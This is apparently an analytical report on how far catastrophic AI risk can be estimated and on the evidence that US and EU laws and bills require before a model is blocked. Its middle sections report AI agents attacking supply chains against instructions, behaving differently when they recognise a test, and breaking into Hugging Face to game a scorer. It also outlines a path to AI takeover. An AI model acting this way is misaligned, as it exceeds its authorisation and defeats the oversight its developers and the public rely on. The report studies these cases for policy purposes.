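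Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good track record does not help show whether a forecaster's estimates for very rare events can be trusted. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. A forecaster who inflates every one-in-a-million danger to 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

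*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical estimates are clearer than words like "negligible" and help track how opinion changes with new evidence. Its main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in December 2021 and 70% two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still predicting it would not happen. The example supports the case for forecasting, but those forecasters had evidence of troop movements and found out within weeks whether they were right.

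A reader of the original essay gave a better reply, which was that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no reference class for that either. They decline to examine whether forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they hold that whoever wants restrictions must justify them. That is a rule about the burden of proof, and a legislature could choose the opposite rule, as Congress did for new drugs. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a finding of fact, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is small.

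Counting past deaths doesn't help estimate the risk either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, which is not what people are worried about.

### What a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and for computer hacking the result can be close to conclusive. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Those two discoveries prove that the model can find and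 exploit software flaws, even if a regulator disputes the design of the benchmark.

A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest in tests on real software and hardware. This is useful evidence of a limit because Irregular is an outside testing company, but a user with better tools or more patience might get further with the same model.

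### What a model will do

A separate question is whether a model will use its abilities against the wrong target, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied before Astra's release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenAI models difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The aim was to test whether the models would slip malicious code into software outside the challenge, a type of supply-chain attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make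 the limits explicit.

OpenAI had meanwhile built its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra therefore looks far better than Sol in this test, although it looked far worse in the other. Both results may be correct, since each test covers only one kind of situation. OpenAI's test drew on a known incident, and a developer can train a model to avoid a known mistake without making it more careful in general. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, favours that explanation and notes that Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks to a factor of two or three in more realistic work settings.

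A perfect score over a few hundred runs, like a storage tank's clean record, cannot rule out a low failure rate. The model could still fail about 1% of the time. A popular model may carry out millions of tasks, so that rate could mean tens of thousands of failures.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test. They may then behave better because they suspect they are being watched, which is the usual worry, or worse because they think nothing is at stake. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three Anthropic models that reached real companies' systems because of a mistake in a test's setup. One recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking. Another noted that its actions would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation after all. The third and newest model stopped. Souly and colleagues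 think awareness of the simulation may explain some of Astra's behaviour, but they remain concerned. The 29.2% is therefore good evidence that Astra's training failed to keep it within bounds in those simulations, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often Astra would do the same in real use.

### A trial with novices

Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. The best public evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. About half could use the internet but no AI. The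 rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it. The estimate is this imprecise because hardly anyone succeeded in either group. Experts and superforecasters forecast the success rates poorly, predicting 27% with AI and 12% without, even though the question was settled within months.

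Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that AI helped at all at about 85%. A licensing body could reasonably find it more likely than not that these models gave novices some help. But it could not rule out either that they gave none or that they more than doubled the chance of success.

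The trial also tested only part of the risk. Participants were novices who did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and a trained biologist might benefit much more from the same model. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents (models working on long tasks without supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each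 other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They do not seem to have been trying to hurt anyone.

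The breach proves that OpenAI's isolation of its agents failed, that hundreds of agents can cooperate for days on a project nobody gave them, and that they will knowingly break rules to get a good score. All of this was previously open to argument. No one can dismiss it as an artefact of simulation, because the victim was a real company.

But the breach does not provide a probability. The 700 attackers were in contact with each other, so they are closer to one event than to 700. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of Sol with its cyber filters off. The incident is therefore better evidence about the danger of testing models inside a company than of selling them. METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it caught those agents making mistakes.

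How far the breach was from a catastrophe is a matter of opinion, even among people who know the facts well. Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure describes progress towards a takeover, not the probability of one. In her argument, agents would still have to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit later and more capable models to it, and gain control of the company while governments and armies came to depend on its systems. She expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The breach makes that first step more plausible, but it is hardly evidence about the later ones.

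It would help to know how many times models had the opportunity to do something like this and didn't. Anthropic went through 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, about one in every 47,000. In most of those runs the model presumably had no way to reach the internet, so the figure doesn't show how often models do this when they can. If, hypothetically, only 30 runs had offered internet access, the rate would be one in ten. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. Good logs could eventually provide frequencies for break-ins, though not for disasters that have never happened.

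### Multiplying the unknowns

Turning this evidence into a yearly risk of mass death requires a chain of estimates. The example below concerns biological attacks by people who use an AI model. All the figures are invented except the two higher multipliers, which come from the Boston trial.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
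| Multiplier from AI | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Deaths if an attack succeeds | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| **Extra successful attacks per year** | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 25,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| **Expected extra deaths per year** | 0.0001 | 4 | 160,000 |

The number of extra successful attacks is the number of attempts, times the chance of success without AI, times the multiplier minus one. With a multiplier of 1.4, for example, AI adds 40% to the number of successful attacks. With a multiplier of 1, AI adds no deaths, whatever the other figures are, and the trial did not rule out a multiplier of 1.

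The highest total is 1.6 billion times the lowest, even though no single row looks absurdly wide. That ratio exaggerates the uncertainty, because the figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If instead each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from about 0.01 to 1,300 extra deaths a year, which is still a factor of about 110,000. But the errors may well not be independent. For instance, if biology is easier than experts think, more people may try and more of them may succeed, which widens the range again.

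Better trials would do little to narrow the range. Even if researchers established that the multiplier was exactly 1.4, the 90% range would shrink only from a factor of about 110,000 to about 80,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of deaths and from how many people try and succeed without AI. Researchers cannot estimate these by testing the model, because they depend on facts about terrorism and epidemics.

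The estimate also depends heavily on which average is used. The middle estimate is 4 deaths a year, but the same assumptions give an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of about 2,000, which is above the top of the 90% range. A few extreme combinations of inputs account for nearly all of that mean. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, found a similar problem in a chain of estimates about losing control of AI, put the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6%, and warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are this uncertain. Commenters on a forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, disagreed about whether the geometric mean was the right alternative. A regulator that compares expected losses has to use the arithmetic mean, so its decision would depend mostly on the extreme combinations, which are the part of the estimate it knows least about.

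If the law allowed refusal only where a model added more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a successful attack, this chain could not settle the case, because its middle figure is below that threshold and its high figure is far above it. The licensing body would need one of the decision rules for deep uncertainty, or a different kind of threshold.

### What "low risk" means

Developers' own reports mostly don't give probabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra describes the model as significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. This comparison, which is based on tests, doesn't show whether either model is safe enough. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), objects to drawing general conclusions about a model's character from tests of everyday use.

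When a developer calls a risk low, it is usually giving its overall judgement. In a 2025 pilot report, for example, Anthropic considered whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage the company's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible, and gave no figure. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings describe how dangerous a model's abilities are, not how likely anyone is to be hurt.

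Words like "low" can conceal large disagreements. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an AI optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

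Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would like AI regulation to rely more directly on estimated risk eventually, but they call current risk estimates "highly unreliable". They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose which abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and base most decisions on tests of those abilities. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem, since somebody still has to estimate how much risk a given ability creates. Koessler et al. also warn that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

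Two years later, most of the difficulties remain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved how far capability tests can support decisions about risk, how to combine test results with incident reports and uplift trials, and how to present an estimate without hiding its uncertainty. For severe events with little or no history, analysts may have to rely on expert opinion, whose limits in this field nobody has explored well. Researchers have made some progress on cyber risk, building nine models that break an attack into steps and estimate each one, much as in the biological example. Cyberattacks are frequent enough to supply data for some of those steps, so usable numbers will probably appear first in this area.

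### What could be proved today

If a licensing body had to make findings of fact about a frontier model today, it could easily support some of them but could not support others at all.

| Claim | Can anyone prove it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Yes | One verified success is enough |
| A safeguard failed a test | Yes | The failure is on record |
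| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Only in part | Better tools or more skilled users may bring it out |
| The model will respect its limits in real use | No | Results differ between tests, and models may recognise a test |
| The model adds less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of mass death | No | Key steps in the estimate have no data |
| The model adds *more* than that | No | The same steps are missing |

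The last two rows matter most if a statute sets its threshold as a probability of mass death. A regulator that had to prove the risk was above the threshold would lose, and so would a developer that had to prove it was below. Assigning the burden of proof in the statute would therefore in effect decide every application in advance.

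## What evidence do AI laws and bills require before a model can be blocked?

The main AI laws and bills use phrases such as "foreseeable and material risk" instead of a numerical probability, which would be difficult to prove. They differ on who must show that a model meets the standard, how strong the evidence must be and how long a block can last. In Europe, officials can already take a model off the market. California and New York have laws on frontier models, but neither state can block a model for being dangerous, and in Congress that power exists only in bills.

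### What counts as a catastrophe

Most American proposals take their definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

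The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the numbers and most of the wording. It adds cyber weapons to the list and counts any weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", whether or not it is expert-level. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion set how severe the harm must be, but only the phrase "foreseeable and material" covers how likely it must be, and neither text explains that phrase further. Justice Stevens's one-in-a-thousand risk from petrol vapour would probably count as material, and his one-in-a-billion risk from a glass of water probably would not, but officials and judges would have to decide about everything in between. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up. If a model helped a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each,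 the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold.

### Taking a model off the European market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the broader idea of "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights and requires no particular death toll. The law presumes that a general-purpose model can pose such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office in August 2026.

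Articles 90 to 93 set out the procedure. A panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may demand documents from the developer, and the AI Office may test the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

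| Measure | Extra condition |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with the developer's legal duties | None |
| Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

Read literally, the AI Act requires the Commission to have better evidence to ask for a stronger safeguard than to remove the model from sale. This is probably a drafting accident, and general EU law should limit its effect. The Commission's measures must be proportionate, so before ordering withdrawal it would need to explain why a milder measure would not work. It would struggle to do that without a concern at least as serious and substantiated as the one required for the milder measure. The rule in *Pfizer* against acting on purely hypothetical risks should also apply. But a developer would have to rely on these general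 principles, because the withdrawal clause contains no evidence standard.

Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no expiry date for a restriction, but a developer can challenge it in the EU's courts. The power to withdraw a model covers only models on the market. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so the power would not have applied to that model.

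### The bans that California and New York dropped

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a company promises not to release a model above some level of danger and then releases it anyway, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company chooses the level, and the law doesn't let any official stop the release.

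An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version drops the ban and follows California's approach, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

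Even the original ban would have been very different from a licensing requirement. Developers would have judged their own models, and the state would have had to sue and prove that the risk was unreasonable. Critics of such wording usually complain that nobody can tell in advance what it forbids. Courts regularly decide whether drivers and surgeons took unreasonable risks, and they can compare a defendant's conduct with long-established practice and a large record of accidents. They would have little of either for frontier models, so a developer could reasonably find the rule hard to follow, and the state would have found it at least as hard to enforce.

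Illinois has adopted a law similar to those in California and New York. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the Illinois law is the only one of the three to require third-party audits. Officials in California and New York therefore rely largely on developers' own reports, which would be a serious handicap if either state later wanted to block a model.

### The FRONTIER Act's two risk thresholds

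Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill grew out of their June draft of a Great American AI Act, which also covered topics such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

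The bill would let a large developer release a new model without anyone's approval, but the developer would have to register with the Department of Commerce, pay a fee and publish its risk assessments by the day of release. The Department would license "independent verification organizations" to assess developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The bill would also bar states from imposing pre-release approval requirements that relate to catastrophic risk.

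An inspector would check whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This is the same comparison of *p* × *H* with *B*, and it has the same weakness because nobody has a reliable value for *p*.

A model that fails this test could still go on sale. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to the inspector's recommendations, and the inspector would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The inspector would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if the failure also posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The referral would be due within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order under section 8.

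Section 8 does not mention benefits, so the two tests can conflict. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and its worst accident would cost $1 trillion. It passes the inspector's test if the chance of the accident is below 2%. At 1%, it should pass, but the Secretary could still find that the risk is foreseeable and material and suspend the model.

### When is a risk imminent?

Under section 8, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. The Secretary may therefore act when the risk is present or impending, even if the disaster itself is not. If a model can already help somebody build a biological weapon, the risk is present even if building the weapon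 would take two years. Pesticide law is stricter here, because an "imminent hazard" generally requires that harm be likely during the cancellation proceedings.

On this reading, the word "imminent" excludes little beyond orders based on what a more capable successor model might do someday. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant more by such a strong word, but courts normally follow a statute's own definition, so the developer would have the weaker argument.

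Because section 8 covers development and internal use, it could have applied to the agents in the Hugging Face breach. The damage fell far short of the bill's limits, but the Secretary would only have to find a material risk of a much worse incident. The breach is decent evidence of such a risk, at least until the developer has fixed whatever let the agents out.

### From a provisional order to a final one

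The Secretary would act in two stages. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.

The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses a week after the decision or at the end of the 45 days, whichever comes first. A developer that asks on the first day would have a decision by day 31 and could be free of the order by day 38. If it waits until day 10, the decision might not come until day 40, and the order would end on day 45.

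To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in effect. The final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with its factual basis and the main reasons. It lasts 90 days, so a model could be blocked for about four and a half months before the first renewal. The Secretary may renew the order as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

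If the Secretary misses the deadline, the developer may resume, and the Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. By contrast, a company still cannot start producing a new industrial chemical when EPA is late. The FRONTIER Act's rule suits an emergency power, but it would be generous to developers if Commerce had too few experts to finish its analysis in six weeks.

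The bill also gives Commerce an incentive not to publish methods for assessing such risks. If the Secretary has published any, the Department must apply them to the model before making a finding and include the results; otherwise it can skip this step. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise against publishing, although published methods would help everyone else predict what the Secretary will do.

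### "Adequate evidence"

If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes this as "the burden of justifying the order", which sounds more demanding. The bill does not define "adequate evidence".

Federal contracting rules define "adequate evidence" as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something occurred. An agency with adequate evidence of misconduct can suspend a company from government work pending an investigation. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. To exclude the company for a longer fixed period, the agency generally needs a preponderance of the evidence. If courts gave "adequate evidence" the same meaning in the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could keep a provisional order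 in force without showing that the danger is more likely than not.

That would make sense for a 45-day order, but the bill omits the second half of the contracting model. It sets no standard of proof for the finding behind a final order, even though renewals could keep that order in force for years. A sensible amendment would require a preponderance of the evidence for the final order, or at least for the first renewal, when Commerce will have had more than four months to test the AI model.

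How much difference this would make depends on what the Secretary has to prove. Suppose evaluators estimate a 30% chance that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the Secretary must show that the model has this ability, the order would fail under a preponderance standard. If the Secretary must show only a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass death, the 30% is part of the risk, and the remaining dispute is whether the estimate is sound. The second reading fits the bill's wording better. Under it, uncertainty about the model would not by itself prevent an order, unlike in the Benzene case, provided that the estimate rests on real evidence.

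The Secretary would also choose the officer who conducts the hearing. No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Federal courts in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A developer that believes the Secretary has simply made a mistake could therefore wait up to 45 days before a judge looks at the evidence, and defying an order in the meantime could cost it $10 million a day.

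The bill would also limit the government by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers have an obvious interest in such a clause after the government halted two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so an official who gave a different reason might avoid it.

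### What critics say about the bill

The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the June draft as it stood. It wanted narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers, and said a bill with those changes would be an excellent first step. Many supporters of regulation preferred the July version. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called it "meaningfully better" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but said important issues remained.

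Critics still object mainly to preemption. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. None of those laws lets a state block a model, so states would lose sources of evidence but no power to refuse. It isn't clear that the clause would also preempt a plain ban on unreasonable risk like New York's original one, because such a ban is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting.

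*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted the bill to deal more directly with models that escape. In August he pushed for new language on containment and for a committee vote in September. Stronger containment rules would also reduce the evidence problem, because a breach of a specific rule is much easier to prove than a material risk of 50 deaths.

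### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating AI developers like itself. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would have to test their models for these risks and pay for an independent evaluation. The framework also sets out ways an agency might block a dangerous model.

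Under the main option, an agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards.

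The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Three of these grounds are that evidence is missing or unreliable, which an agency can prove without knowing how dangerous the model is. For example, it could use records to show that the evaluator had two days and no access to the unprotected model. As in drug law, too little information is a reason to refuse. This is the framework's best feature, because estimates of catastrophic risk are so poor.

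The fourth ground is weaker than it looks. The framework suggests several possible safeguards against overreach, one of which is that the agency "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". If lawmakers adopted it, and both the developer and its evaluator called the risk low, the agency could do nothing about the risk itself, even if its own scientists or an intelligence service had good reason to disagree. The safeguard would prevent an official from blocking a model on a hunch or in order to punish a company, but it would also make the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

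Another safeguard would require the agency to sue before imposing any remedy. If the risk was imminent, the agency could issue a provisional order, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic presents all these safeguards as options that lawmakers can combine, and says they could start with a lighter system and strengthen it later.

By October Anthropic had settled on the court option. The draft bill it circulated in Congress would let a federal judge in Washington, D.C., suspend a model at the request of the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft omits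 chemical and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover.

Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. No other federal department could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

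Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. They differ mainly in what happens while the evidence is incomplete. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary block a model and makes the developer wait for a court, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge. A judge is better protected from political pressure than the Secretary and can act within hours in an emergency. But judges are used to asking whether harm is likely, as in *Winter*, and the draft requires an imminent risk without stating how sure the judge must be, so judges may demand too much evidence.

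### Bills that avoid estimating the risk

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make deployment depend on testing. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

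The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, however, sets no passing score. A company that cooperated fully could deploy a model that had done badly in every test, although the Department would then know about the danger and would have to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Testing models before setting a standard is reasonable if the government does not yet know what a passing score should be, but it works poorly if a dangerous model arrives before Congress has decided. Developers object that they would have to hand over code and model weights on request, which would give spies and thieves another place to find them.

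The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the Department could then order a slowdown or shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). An incident is much easier to prove than a probability of harm. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and both limits would probably have excluded that breach.

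A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, with a companion by Representative Greg Casar, would require no evidence about any particular model. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, it would pause systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal safety review process is running, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Officials can easily check the number of operations, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. The limit is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the pause would also cover many models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

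### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the revised bill's text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

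Trahan's changes respond to the complaints about preemption. Better incident reports would also give the Secretary more information, whatever "adequate evidence" turns out to mean. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain, because the President's party will no longer control Congress.

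The table compares the main texts as they stood at the end of November 2026, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Text | What triggers a block | Who must prove it | Standard of proof | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | None stated for withdrawal | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | No power to block | – | – | – | – |
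| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, if the developer asks for a hearing | "Adequate evidence" | Up to 45 days | Commerce; courts hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary | None stated | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Federal courts in Washington, under arbitrary-and-capricious review |
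| Anthropic's June framework | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or an assessor's finding of significant risk | The agency | None stated | Until the developer corrects the violation, for a ban on further models | A court, before or after the block depending on the option chosen |
| Anthropic's October draft, as CNA describes it | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause | Commerce, in court | Not reported | Not reported | A federal judge, before the block begins |
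| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Failure to take part in federal testing | The government, if it seeks a fine | None stated | Until the developer complies | Federal courts |

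## Would a refusal to allow an AI model survive in court?

No US court appears to have decided whether the government may keep a frontier model off the market because of what it might do. The closest example came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. The government disclosed very little evidence of danger, and the statute it relied on gives judges little power to demand more. Courts would review a refusal under an ordinary licensing law more strictly.

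### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Reuters cites a person close to the company as saying that the government tested Fable before its release and approved it (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

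At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in any country. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

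Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

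### What Amazon found

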